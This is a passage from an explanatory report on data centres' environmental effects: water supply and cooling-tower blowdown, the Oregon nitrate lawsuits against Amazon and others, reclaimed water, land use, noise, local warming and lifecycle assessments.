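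### The cost of pipes and treatment plants

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates that American data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if water efficiency stays at its 2024 level. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. The new capacity would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion, or $2 billion to $24 billion if water use per kilowatt-hour falls by 10% a year.

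These figures are based on an average peaking factor of 4.5. They represent the value of the capacity data centres would occupy, some of which already exists, so they are not a forecast of spending. Even $58 billion would be about 6% of the trillion dollars that developers would spend on North American data centres from 2025 to 2030 under one projection.

Small towns often lack the spare water treatment capacity to supply a large data centre. In a 2006 survey, the latest available, American water systems had an average of 0.72 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity each. A 100 MW site with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, and more in a hot climate.

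Developers often pay for the expansion. Amazon has committed up to $400 million for water systems in Louisiana, and Microsoft agreed to pay $25 million in Leesburg, Virginia. Such agreements can protect residents from higher bills, but finding and developing a new water source can still take 20 years. According to county records, the later expansion of a Google project in Virginia would limit the water available for other development.

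### Uruguay, Indiana and northern Virginia

In Uruguay, Google planned a data centre that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. The country then had its worst drought in seven decades, and the plan met public opposition. Google switched to air cooling, and the government approved the revised project. The data centre had not yet been built, so it did not cause the shortage, but the original design would have added to demand for drinking water in dry years.

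Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, cools its servers with recirculated liquid but also evaporates water outdoors on the hottest days. The city has agreed to supply up to 30 million litres a day, and full delivery should begin in 2031. Until then, the campus may not be able to run at full capacity. The wider expansion of the city's water and wastewater systems, which also serves other businesses, will cost more than $1.1 billion: $560 million for new supply, $225 million for existing infrastructure and $350 million for wastewater treatment. So far the main effects are delay and expense, and there is no sign that residents have gone without water.

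Northern Virginia is the clearest case of a feared shortage that has not happened. In 2026 the conservation group American Rivers named the Potomac the most endangered river in the United States, citing data centres as a main threat to Washington's drinking water. The Potomac basin has more than 290 data centres, with about 5,400 MW of computing capacity. On a peak day they evaporate about 57 million litres of water, or 1.9% of what the region's three main utilities can deliver.

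This is partly because the utilities are large and many of the data centres use dry cooling. If all the data centres served by Loudoun Water used evaporative cooling, they could exhaust the utility's spare capacity on the hottest days. The river also needs monitoring, because data centres already account for up to 12% of the region's water consumption in summer. One projection puts their peak consumption above 300 million litres a day by 2050, more than five times today's.

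### The dispute in England

In England, the evidence is weak for both reassuring and alarming claims about data centres' water use. The technology trade body techUK surveyed data centre operators and reported that most sites used little water. But participation was voluntary, so the heaviest users may be missing from the results.

The Government Digital Sustainability Alliance, which brings together government departments and their technology suppliers, warned of a massive water shortfall. In *Data dive*, Adshead (2026) reports that the dataset the Alliance used does not support the forecast.

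Neither claim shows whether a particular utility could supply its data centres in a heatwave. Thames Water, the country's largest water company, has discussed restricting or objecting to their water use during the hottest periods. That suggests concern about peak demand, but it isn't evidence of a national shortage.

### What operators have to disclose

The European Union requires data centre operators to report their water usage effectiveness (WUE). Germany also requires this under its own energy law but sets no limit. Singapore has a target of 2.0 litres per kilowatt-hour for new sites, which many could meet while relying entirely on evaporation for cooling. California and Texas require reports of water use.

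Other American states are considering bills with varying requirements. Caltech notes that many leave unclear whether the reported information would help a community judge if its water supply could support a proposed data centre. Neither an annual total nor an annual WUE is enough to make that judgement.

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* proposes reporting a peak WUE alongside the annual figure, calculated for the day of the year when water consumption per kilowatt-hour is highest. If the computing load is steady, this equals the annual WUE multiplied by the peaking factor. Microsoft's sites in northern Virginia averaged only 0.14 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2023, but planning records for its Leesburg campus imply 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour on a peak day, similar to a site with cooling towers.

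Some operators and local governments treat water figures as trade secrets. Citizens' groups in South Carolina and Wisconsin have gone to court to obtain them. Utilities need peak figures before they agree to supply a site, so the information often exists but is not public.

### "Water positive" pledges

Several technology companies have pledged to become "water positive", meaning they will replenish more water than they consume. They fund projects such as river and wetland restoration and count the estimated gains against their own use.

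Companies' water projects help a data centre's neighbours only if the gains occur in the river basin that supplies the data centre. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* finds that companies report these gains over such broad areas that readers often cannot tell which basin benefits. Even a project in the right basin may provide water in winter, when the data centre needs little.

Repairing leaks in the host town's pipes is more useful, because it saves treated water every day, including the hottest. American utilities lose about a fifth of their treated water to leaks and other causes. But the potential savings in small towns are limited. If Lebanon loses water at the national rate, ending all losses would free about 3.4 million litres a day at full output, roughly a ninth of what Meta has reserved.

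*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* therefore suggests a "pipe neutral" pledge, under which a company adds as much capacity to the local system as it takes. It measures the effect as

(capacity added − capacity allocated to the site) ÷ capacity available before the project

A score below −1 means the town cannot supply the site, and a score above zero means the town ends up with more spare capacity than before. For example, a site that takes 4.5 million litres a day from a town with 7.6 million to spare, and adds no capacity, scores about −0.6. This addresses the peak-day problem that "water positive" pledges miss, but it does not protect the river, because a larger treatment plant lets a town take more water from its source. If the source is already running low, this worsens the shortage.

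## Sewage and cooling wastewater

Data centre wastewater consists of ordinary sewage from staff and blowdown, the mineral-rich water that operators drain from cooling towers to prevent scale and corrosion.

The people at a data centre produce little sewage. CA3 expected at most 35 people on site a day. Even if each of them used as much water as a whole American home uses indoors, they would produce about 18,000 litres of sewage a day. A 100 MW site with cooling towers can discharge more than 60 times as much blowdown.

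### How much a cooling tower drains

When water evaporates from a cooling tower, its dissolved minerals stay behind, so the remaining water gets saltier. Operators drain some of it and top the tower up with fresh water, called makeup. The *cycles of concentration* are the salt concentration in the tower divided by that in the makeup, so at four cycles the tower water is four times as salty as the makeup.

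In steady operation, as much water enters the tower as leaves it:

makeup = evaporation + blowdown

The same is true of salt. Blowdown carries out all the salt that the makeup brings in, at a concentration higher by the number of cycles, so

makeup = cycles × blowdown

Combining the two gives

blowdown = evaporation ÷ (cycles − 1)

This ignores the few droplets that blow out of the tower. If 100 MW of servers run at full load and the towers evaporate 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the site loses 3.6 million litres a day to the air. At four cycles it drains a third as much again:

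| Cycles of concentration | Blowdown (million litres a day) | Makeup (million litres a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Going from two cycles of concentration to four saves 2.4 million litres of water a day, while going from four to ten saves only another 0.8 million and leaves much saltier water to dispose of. The total amount of salt discharged still falls as cycles rise, because the site takes in less water and therefore less salt.

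### What blowdown contains and where it goes

Most of the substances in blowdown were already in the water supply, including calcium, other salts and, in farming areas, nitrate. Operators also add chemicals. On OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026), Kaleb Lay of the advocacy group Oregon Rural Action said these include descaling agents and biocides, which kill microbes. In *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (Kucinski, 2026), the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) lists both source water and additives as challenges and asks companies to be open about them.

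Under Oregon's rules, the main options for a company are to spread the water on land, release it into a river or lake, or send it to a city sewer. The state's standard permits cover up to 25,000 gallons (95,000 litres) a day on land and 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres) a day into surface water. Larger discharges need a permit written for the site. At four cycles, the 100 MW data centre in the example would discharge about 13 times the land limit but stay within the surface water limit.

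That discharge would noticeably affect a small stream but barely change a large river. Suppose a stream carries 125 litres a second, is as salty as the site's water supply, and is 10°C cooler than the blowdown. The blowdown, at 14 litres a second, would warm the stream by about 1°C and make it 30% saltier. It would remove little of the site's heat, because at 10°C above the stream it carries only about 0.6 MW of the site's 100 MW.

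Six Oregon cities, including Portland, The Dalles and Boardman, have data centres connected to their sewers. The cities issue the sewer permits themselves, and Kucinski names volume, heat and added treatment as the main considerations. The example site would discharge 1.2 million litres a day, about as much as 2,600 homes and more than a town of Boardman's size produces.

The composition of blowdown causes problems as well as its volume. Sewage works use bacteria to break down organic waste, and blowdown dilutes that waste while adding little for the bacteria to feed on. Biocides in the blowdown can also harm the bacteria if enough is still active when it reaches the works. Ordinary treatment removes little of the dissolved salt, so most of it still reaches the river. *AWS Water Use in Oregon* (Schilz, 2026), a presentation by one of Amazon's water specialists, gives protecting the "biological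 balance in treatment systems" as a reason the company sends cooling water to irrigation instead.

Blowdown rises and falls with evaporation, so a site that uses evaporative cooling only in hot weather also produces most of its wastewater then. Sewers often have room for it on dry days, because they usually fill up during heavy rain. Streams can dilute less of it, since their flow tends to be low in hot weather.

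### Electricity for supplying and treating the water

Water utilities use electricity to move and treat the water, and the data centre's meter does not record it. At four cycles, the example site takes in 200 cubic metres an hour. Each kilowatt-hour that utilities use per cubic metre therefore adds 0.2 MW, or 0.17% of the 120 MW the site draws at a PUE of 1.2.

Lifting a cubic metre of water by 100 metres takes 0.27 kWh before pump losses, which would add only about 0.05% to the example site's power use. Treatment and long pipelines add more. The permit study for CA3 attributes 2 tonnes of emissions a year to water, which implies about 4.6 kWh per cubic metre at the local utility's emission rate. With that much energy per cubic metre, the example site's water would need about 0.9 MW, or 0.8% of its power use. The 2 tonnes is rounded, but even the top of the rounding range gives slightly less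 than 1%.

This estimate is probably high because it counts every litre as treated sewage, although three-quarters of the water evaporates. This is consistent with the San José study, in which emissions from water were 0.63% of those from electricity.

The electricity used for water therefore does not outweigh the savings from evaporative cooling. If cooling towers lower the PUE from 1.5 to 1.2, they save 30 MW at this site, more than 30 times the power used for water. A site supplied by desalination or a very long uphill pipeline would need a separate calculation.

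### Nitrate in Morrow County, Oregon

The best-known pollution case involving data centre wastewater concerns nitrate in the Lower Umatilla Basin, a farming area in Oregon's Morrow and Umatilla counties. Nitrate is a form of nitrogen that feeds crops, and any they don't absorb can wash into groundwater. In drinking water, it can stop a baby's blood from carrying enough oxygen. The federal limit is 10 milligrams per litre. Since 2024, the state's health authority has found at least 634 household wells with unsafe levels, some nearly ten times the limit (Baumhardt, 2026, *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution*).

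Farms are the main source. State of Oregon's *Nitrate Contamination* gives estimates from a 2011 analysis:

| Source of nitrate | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Irrigated farmland | 70% |
| Large dairy and cattle farms | 13% |
| Animal pastures | 8% |
| Food-processing wastewater reused for irrigation | 5% |
| Household septic systems and other sources | 5% |

The analysis has no separate category for data centres, and Amazon only began operating them in the basin that year. It therefore cannot show how much they have added since. It does support Amazon's point that the problem is older than its data centres. The state had already designated the basin for special management in 1990.

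The Port of Morrow, a public body that runs industrial parks beside the Columbia River, collects wastewater from food processors, data centres and other businesses and pipes it to farms. This can be a sensible way to reuse water and fertiliser if the crops can take up the nitrogen, but for years the port spread too much in winter, when the fields could not absorb it. InvestigateWest's *Water contamination worsened as DEQ went easy on Port of Morrow* describes hundreds of tons of excess nitrogen reaching farmland year after year. The 5% in the state's table is an average for the whole basin, so wastewater could account for a much larger share of the nitrate in wells near those fields.

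#### What Amazon's data centres added

In *Pearson, et al. v. Amazon Data Services, Inc* (2026), residents allege that Amazon passes water through its cooling systems three or four times, that evaporation concentrates the nitrate, and that some of the wastewater goes into open canals and some to the port. They say that from 2019 to 2022, wastewater from one data centre averaged 14.8 milligrams of nitrate per litre, and averages at another reached 56.6.

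Evaporation raises the concentration of nitrate without creating any. According to Elkhorn Media Group's *Amazon reaches $20.5 million settlement in LUBGWMA contamination lawsuit* (2026), Amazon says that its water supply may already contain nitrate and that the company adds no material before discharge. If the water in its towers became four times as concentrated, a reading of 56.6 milligrams per litre would mean that the supply already contained about 14, which is above the legal limit for drinking water. On this account, the data centres mostly moved nitrate from one place to another, which can still do harm if it ends up in a field uphill of a well.

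Multiplying the alleged volumes and concentrations gives a rough comparison with two other companies that use the port. The figures for those two companies, also allegations, come from Bloomberg Government's *Tillamook, Portland General Electric Sued Over Nitrate Discharge* (2025).

| Company | Wastewater (million gallons a year) | Nitrate (mg per litre) | Nitrate (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
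| Amazon | at least 250 | 14.8 to 56.6 | 14 to 54 |
| Portland General Electric | 900 | nearly 40 | about 130 |
| Columbia River Processing (Tillamook cheese) | 360 | more than 20 | more than 27 |

The discharge in Amazon's row is hard to reconcile with the company's own figures. Schilz reports that Amazon used 284 million gallons across Oregon in 2024, including 136 million from the port. Discharging 250 million gallons would leave very little to evaporate. The residents may have counted other years, older cooling systems or water that Amazon left out. If Amazon's port sites took in 136 million gallons and discharged a quarter of it, the discharge would contain only 2 to 7 tonnes of nitrate a year at the same concentrations.

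The effect of the discharge also depends on its timing. According to Amazon's presentation, its Oregon sites now use water for cooling during about 7% of the year, on the hottest days, when crops are growing and can absorb some nitrate. But the port stores wastewater in ponds and may spread it later. The residents also argue that Amazon's water fills storage the port needs for other companies' waste, so more of that waste goes onto fields untreated. This could make Amazon's effect larger than its own tonnage suggests, but nobody has published an estimate of the difference.

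Data centres probably contribute a small share of the nitrate across the basin, but their contribution at any given well is uncertain. Amazon is paying for two treatment plants, due in 2027, that will let the port supply river water instead of groundwater. If the river water contains less nitrate, the blowdown will too, but the nitrate already underground will remain.

#### The court cases

Amazon agreed in March 2026 to pay $20.5 million without admitting liability. McNamara (2026) reports in *Amazon Will Pay $20.5 Million Over Claims Data Centers Polluted Eastern Oregon* that the settlement has preliminary approval and that a hearing on its fairness will take place on 12 January 2027. The court has not ruled on whether Amazon contaminated the groundwater.

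The settlement money will go towards public water systems and deeper private wells. Lawyers typically receive 25 to 30% of such settlements, which would leave around $15 million. If all of that went to wells, it would pay for about 370 at the residents' estimate of $40,000 each.

Two other companies have settled, the potato processor Lamb Weston for $25 million and the farm business Madison Ranches for $6.2 million, bringing the total to $51.7 million. The case continues against the port, Portland General Electric, Columbia River Processing and two large farm businesses. OPB's *Federal judge clears path for Eastern Oregon nitrate pollution lawsuit* (2026) reports that a judge allowed the case to go ahead in June 2026, including a claim that companies sent wastewater to the port knowing the port would dispose of it improperly. The judge ruled only that the claims are plausible enough to test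 and did not decide whether they are true.

Accounts of the next steps conflict. OPB's *Lamb Weston latest to settle in NE Oregon groundwater pollution case* (2026) gives a trial date of 3 May 2027 and says the judge granted class action status in June. *Oregon Groundwater Contamination Class-Action Lawsuit* (2024, since updated), a page by the residents' law firm, Hagens Berman, gives September 2027. It also lists arguments for class status that the firm filed in late October, so class status seems to have been undecided then.

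### Cooling with reclaimed sewage

A data centre can also take in reclaimed water, which is sewage treated well enough for uses such as irrigation or cooling. This spares a town's drinking water. At four cycles, the 100 MW example would need the treated sewage of about 10,000 American homes. A gigawatt campus with the same cooling would need the treated sewage of about 100,000 homes, more than most small towns have.

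Reclaimed water is usually saltier than the drinking water it started as, so a cooling tower can reuse it fewer times. Suppose a tower tolerates 1,200 milligrams of salt per litre. Drinking water with 300 milligrams allows four cycles, but reclaimed water with 600 allows only two. The site then takes in 7.2 million litres a day instead of 4.8 million and drains three times as much blowdown. Blowdown returned to the same sewage works makes the reclaimed supply saltier still, unless the works removes the salt or sends the blowdown elsewhere.

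Reuse also depends on keeping the shared system clean. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, a rare bacterium contaminated a water treatment facility during construction of a Meta AI data centre. Water recycling there was not safe to restart until July 2026, according to *Wyoming Water Recycling Finally Safe To Restart After Meta's Data Center Contamination* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

A more basic objection is that treated sewage is usually already in use. Many inland sewage works release it into a river, where it supports wildlife and supplies towns and farms downstream. If a data centre evaporates 3.6 million litres of it a day, the river loses that much water, which matters most in a dry summer.

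Supporters can reply that the cooling towers would otherwise evaporate as much drinking water, often from the same river. In that case, switching to reclaimed water leaves the river no worse off, and it also frees capacity at the drinking water plant. Where a coastal sewage works discharges straight into the sea, reuse takes no water from users downstream.

Cooling with reclaimed water compares well with cooling towers that run on drinking water, but not with dry cooling, which would leave the treated sewage in the river. Reclaimed water is therefore a good way to ease a shortage of treatment capacity, but a poor way to deal with a shortage of river water. An inland town deciding whether to offer it to a data centre needs to know who already depends on the discharge and how low the river gets in the weeks when the towers evaporate most.

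## Land

A data centre takes up its own site, and the power stations, wells and transmission lines that supply it take up land elsewhere.

### Occupation and transformation

Lifecycle assessment measures land use in two ways. *Occupation* is the area in use multiplied by the years of use, so a data centre that covers 10 hectares for 20 years has an occupation of 200 hectare-years. *Transformation* is the area converted from one kind of land to another, such as 10 hectares of pasture turned into an industrial site, and is counted once, when the change happens.

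To turn either figure into an estimate of damage, an analyst needs a score for the quality of the land, such as the share of its natural species that can still live there. One common method is

occupation damage = area × years × quality missing compared with natural land

transformation damage = area × quality lost in the change × years to recover ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for gradual recovery, since the average loss over the recovery period is about half the initial loss. The example below uses invented numbers. A natural wetland scores 1, while an old factory yard and a data centre both score 0.1. The data centre stands for 20 years, and the wetland would take 100 years to recover.

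| Damage from one hectare (quality-weighted hectare-years) | Old factory yard | Wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 18 | 18 |
| Transformation | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 18 | 63 |

Occupation damage is the same for the wetland and the factory yard, because a building on the yard also keeps nature from returning. Transformation damage makes the wetland's total 3.5 times the yard's. Some wetlands never recover, and a score for species does not count the floodwater and carbon that wetlands hold. *Environmentally-Conscious Cloud Orchestration Considering Geo-Distributed Data Centers* (2025) proposes a separate factor for the carbon that plants on a site would have absorbed.

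### Site area per megawatt

CA3, the data centre in Santa Clara, has four storeys and about 468,000 square feet of floor space, so the building covers about 1.1 hectares. The table compares it with three much larger campuses. The research group Epoch AI measured Abilene and Hyperion from satellite images. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives the figures for Quantum Frederick. The capacities listed for the campuses are those their developers plan.

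| Site | Area (hectares) | Capacity | Square metres per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA3, California (building only) | 1.1 | 96 MW | 110 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,100 | 5 GW | 2,200 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 350 | 1.2 GW | 2,900 |
| Quantum Frederick, Maryland | 850 | 2.4 GW | 3,500 |

CA3's plot is larger than its building because it also holds generators and parking. Even if the plot is three times as large as the building, CA3 uses only about 340 square metres of land per megawatt, a tenth as much as Quantum Frederick. If Meta stopped building Hyperion at 2 GW, Hyperion's land use would rise to 5,500 square metres per megawatt.

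AI racks need much less floor space per megawatt than CA3's, but that does little to shrink a campus, because buildings cover only a small part of it. The main building at Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, covers about 7 of the site's 39 hectares. Project Bolt, a proposed campus in Pennsylvania, would have about 5 million square feet of buildings on 700 acres, covering at most a sixth of the land. Substations, roads, ponds and room for expansion take up much of the rest, and developers have little reason to build upwards where land is cheap.

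### How much land data centres occupy in total

No agency counts the land used by data centres, and the published totals are rough estimates. TechTarget multiplies 10,000 data centres worldwide by an average of 40 acres to get 400,000 acres, or about 1,600 square kilometres. That is probably too high, because many smaller data centres occupy just a floor or a room in another building. At Quantum Frederick's ratio of land to capacity, the 114 GW that the IEA counted in 2025 would need 400 square kilometres. Even the higher figure is about 0.001% of the world's land.

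Masley expects US data centres to occupy about 1,400 square miles (3,600 square kilometres) by 2028, equal to 0.3% of the country's prime farmland. This is more than twice TechTarget's worldwide total. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* cites a forecast of 66.7 GW of capacity in 2028, which would need about 240 square kilometres at Quantum Frederick's ratio of land to capacity. Masley argues that data centres use little land, so an overestimate would weaken his argument.

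Other development takes far more land than data centres do. According to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Ground Shift*, developed land in the United States has grown by nearly 48 million acres since 1982. Masley's total for data centres equals about 2% of that growth, and the lower estimate about 0.1%.

### Land for the power supply

*Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land-Use Footprints of Cloud Workloads* (2025) uses two land measures similar to the water measures WUE and EWIF. Land usage effectiveness is the area of the site divided by its IT electricity use. The energy land intensity factor is the land needed to generate a kilowatt-hour.

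The second measure usually matters more. A campus that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. If solar panels average 25% of their maximum output, generating that much electricity in a year takes 4 GW of them. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list a 300 MW solar farm in Texas that covers 931 hectares and a 500 MW farm in Nevada that covers 1,416 hectares. At those densities, the campus's panels would cover 113 to 124 square kilometres.

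The other rows use assumed round numbers:

- Wind turbines average 35% of their maximum output. Their foundations and roads take 0.3 hectares per megawatt, and the whole wind farm takes 34.
- A gas plant runs 90% of the time and takes 0.2 square kilometres per gigawatt. Wells and pipelines add 1 square metre for each megawatt-hour a year.
- A nuclear plant runs 92% of the time and takes 3 square kilometres per gigawatt. Mines and fuel plants add 0.1 square metres for each megawatt-hour a year.

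| Land occupied for one year (square km) | Power plant only | With turbine spacing or fuel extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 113–124 | 113–124 |
| Wind | 9 | 970 |
| Gas | 0.2 | 9 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 4 |
| The campus itself | 2.2–3.5 | – |

The solar figures include the gaps between rows of panels. No row includes factories or the mines that supply metals for the equipment.

Supplying a data centre with solar power takes at least 30 times as much land as the campus itself, while a nuclear plant takes about the same amount as the campus. The figure for wind is a hundred times larger if it includes the space between turbines. Farmers can plant crops in that space, so the smaller figure is the better measure of lost farmland. The larger figure is more relevant to birds and to people who object to the view. Nearly all the land used for gas power is at wells and along pipelines, far from the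 data centre.

These figures match supply and demand over a year, not hour by hour. A campus that relied on solar power alone would need batteries and extra panels for winter. Transmission lines also require land. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report that new lines and substations for a large customer in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, will affect 453 to 1,538 hectares, more than the area of the Abilene campus. Much of that land is farmland, and farmers can usually keep working under power lines.

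Gas power plants are compact enough for a developer to build one beside a data centre. The PORTS campus, planned for a former federal site in Ohio, would fit AI data centres and 10 GW of generation, mostly gas, on about 15 square kilometres.

### The dispute over farmland

Critics say that many new data centres replace farmland or other undeveloped land. *The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation's Agricultural Crisis* (Graddy-Lovelace, 2026) reports that more than a third of American data centres planned or under construction displace farmland, tens of thousands of acres in total. *AI Data Centers Are Replacing Farms, Forests, and Desert* (Davis, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* analysis which found that about 60% of 93 large data centres stood on farmland, forest, shrubland or other undeveloped land. The figures are compatible because the second covers more kinds of land.

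Masley argues that data centres occupy a tiny share of the country's land. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, they occupy 3% of the land and provide 38% of the county's general fund revenue.

By the critics' own figures, if a third of the very large data centres under construction or planned replaced farmland, they would take as much as the United States already loses in seven to eleven weeks. Davis counts 120 such centres under construction and 460 planned. farmdoc daily (2026), a University of Illinois publication, says modern AI sites need 500 to 800 acres each, so a third of the 580 sites would take 97,000 to 155,000 acres. Agri Marketing cites an American Farmland Trust estimate that the country loses 2,000 acres of farmland a day to all other uses. The data centres would probably take less land than this calculation suggests, since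 developers often abandon planned projects.

Data centres are thus a minor threat to the national food supply. The stronger objection is their effect on local tenant farmers. Tenants farm 39% of American farmland, according to Agri Marketing, and they get none of the money when the landlord sells. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a farmer in Haskell County whose landlord sold 600 acres for a Google data centre. The buyer gave the farmer 60 days to finish the crop and leave.

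Landowners can profit greatly from selling to data centre developers. In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, 96 families sold 1,700 acres for $586 million, according to AgWeb's *Land Rush*. That is about $345,000 an acre, a price no farmer could recover by growing crops. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports that another Pennsylvania farmer refused $60,000 an acre for 261 acres and sold the development rights to a land trust for less than $2 million. Without such agreements, farmland sold to developers tends to be lost permanently, because owners rarely return industrial land to farming.

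### Habitat and runoff

Total area is a poor measure of harm to wildlife. At CA3, which replaced older buildings, the main loss was 66 trees. California Energy Commission staff proposed that Vantage plant replacements, survey the site for bats, and keep builders away from active bird nests, typically by 250 to 500 feet. A proposed data centre in the ACE Basin in South Carolina would take about 850 acres of ecologically sensitive countryside. It could also divide the surrounding habitat, an effect that area and tree counts don't measure. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid found that research on these effects is still limited and consists mainly of case studies.

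They also list additional paved surface among the effects of development, but do not measure runoff. Project Bolt's dimensions allow a rough estimate. If its buildings had one storey and its roads and yards covered as much ground as its roofs, about 93 hectares would be hard surface. If 90% of rain runs off hard surfaces and 30% runs off fields, a 50 mm storm would produce about 28,000 cubic metres of extra runoff, enough to worsen flooding and erosion along a small stream.

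A pond 2 metres deep and covering 1.4 hectares, half a percent of the site, could hold all of this water. The developer can therefore avoid lasting runoff problems by building and maintaining enough storage. The risk is greater during construction, when rain can wash bare soil into streams before the ponds and drains are finished.

### Noise

Cooling fans run day and night, and neighbours often describe the sound as a hum or drone. The best available range is from Virginia's legislative audit commission, which measured 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centres. These are A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it, so they can understate how intrusive a low hum is.

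Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid compare the range with a US Environmental Protection Agency guideline of 55 decibels outdoors. The comparison needs an adjustment because the guideline uses a 24-hour average that adds 10 decibels to noise at night. This raises the average for a constant sound by about 6.4 decibels. The reported range becomes 46 to 65 decibels, and a steady hum of 49 decibels exceeds the guideline.

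*FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) lists annoyance, disturbed sleep and a higher risk of heart disease among the effects of environmental noise. The evidence is about noise in general, and nobody has systematically measured these effects around data centres.

On-site power plants can be much louder than fans. A 100 MW gas turbine without silencers produces about 100 decibels at 120 metres from its air intake. Diesel generators produce 86 to 99 decibels at only 7 metres, and operators run them mostly for tests. Silencers, walls and distance reduce the noise, but a campus that generates its own power needs that reduction every night.

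### Warming around data centres

Studies of local warming may measure the temperature of the land surface or of the air. Satellites record surface temperature, which is how hot a roof, road or field would feel to the touch. People nearby feel the air temperature, which can be far lower than that of sunlit asphalt.

Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, compared satellite readings of surface temperature from before and after data centres opened at thousands of sites outside dense cities. After opening, the surface was on average 2.07°C warmer than in the previous five years, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1°C. They found warming of 1°C up to 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km, an area where 343 million people live. They assumed that heat from the servers could be the cause, but without comparison sites they could not separate it from the effect of replacing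 fields with buildings.

Masley checked whether the servers release enough heat. A 100 MW data centre at the centre of a circle with a radius of 1.6 km would supply at most

100,000,000 W ÷ 8,000,000 m² = 12.5 watts per square metre

Outdoor surfaces lose at least 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree they warm. If every watt reached the ground, the surface would warm by about 1°C, less than the 1.5°C that Marinoni and colleagues found at that distance. In practice, most of the heat rises and blows away. Masley assumes that 2 to 5% reaches the ground, which gives 0.02 to 0.05°C. He attributes the rest to roofs and paving that are hotter than grass, but admits that this doesn't explain why the warming appears so suddenly when a data centre opens.

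*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a later study, led by Jiawei Jing, that tested the two causes separately. The study used 13 years of satellite images to compare 12 data centres near Tokyo with control sites.

Replacing fields with buildings cooled the surface there by 1.8 to 2.2°C during the day, because the new roofs reflect more sunlight than crops or open ground. Heat from servers should be easiest to detect at night, but night-time warming across the whole cluster was less than 0.3°C. In dry and continental climates, the surface did warm at night, but the warming began during construction, before any servers were running.

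These results support Masley's view that waste heat barely warms the ground. A roof's effect on ground temperature depends on the roofing material and on what covered the land before, which contradicts the idea that roofs always warm the ground. Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, not a university, but other researchers can repeat the test with satellite data.

Waste heat has a clearer effect on the air close to a site. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) used car-mounted sensors to measure air temperature upwind and downwind of four data centres in the Phoenix area, with capacities from 36 to 169 MW. Downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and up to 2.2°C warmer at times. The difference was detectable up to about 500 metres away. Some of it may come from hot roofs and paving, which the wind also crosses.

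The effect fades quickly because the heat spreads through more air. In a simple calculation, 100 MW of heat mixing into a 3-metre-per-second wind warms the air by about 1.8°C across a layer 300 metres wide and 50 metres deep. Once the heat has spread through a layer 1 km wide and 300 metres deep, the warming is less than 0.1°C. Jing's study also puts air warming in dry climates at under 1°C within a few hundred metres of the cooling vents.

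The Phoenix sites mostly use air-based cooling, which releases heat directly into the air. Evaporative towers carry much of the heat away as water vapour, so switching to dry cooling saves water but can warm the nearby air. The warming could also reach further at a gigawatt campus, which releases about six times as much heat as the largest site in the Phoenix study. No major data centre market requires developers to assess local warming before they build.

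## What whole-life studies find, and why their shares differ

A few studies count a data centre's facility, its computers and their use together, which shows how the parts compare over its whole life, as assessments of single buildings, chips and cooling towers do not.

### Four assessments

An early benchmark from 2015 covers a working data centre in the UK. The researchers combined data on physical materials with economic data that convert spending into environmental effects. Generating the site's electricity did the most harm overall, followed by waste from refining metals for the computers and the electricity network. The site used outside air for cooling, so making its computers did more harm than running its cooling and electrical equipment. The researchers also modelled an efficient Swedish site that replaced its servers every 15 months, where manufacturing did almost twice as much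 harm as operation.

In 2025 Microsoft researchers published a comparison of four cooling methods in *Nature*. They followed chips, servers, buildings and cooling equipment from raw materials to disposal, and counted energy and water use at power stations and factories. Compared with air cooling, liquid cooling cut emissions over a data centre's whole life by 15 to 21%, energy demand by 15 to 20% and water consumption by 31 to 52%. Cold plates did about as well as immersing whole servers in fluid. One of the two immersion methods uses PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that regulators may restrict. Totals for carbon, energy and water don't reflect this drawback.

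Switching from a typical grid to fully renewable electricity cut emissions by 85 to 90% with every cooling method, far more than changing the cooling did. Electricity must therefore cause at least that share of emissions on a typical grid. The study covers ordinary processors, not AI chips.

The French developer Mistral AI worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the environment agency ADEME to assess the footprint of its language model Large 2. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts that footprint after 18 months at 20,400 tCO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent, a unit for metal depletion. The assessment covers stages from data centre construction to users' own devices, and its electricity figures are location-based.

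These totals probably cover use as well as training, because Mistral's breakdown by life stage includes answering users' requests, network traffic and users' devices. However, Mistral calls them the footprint of training, while also mentioning 18 months of use, and *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* attributes them to training alone.

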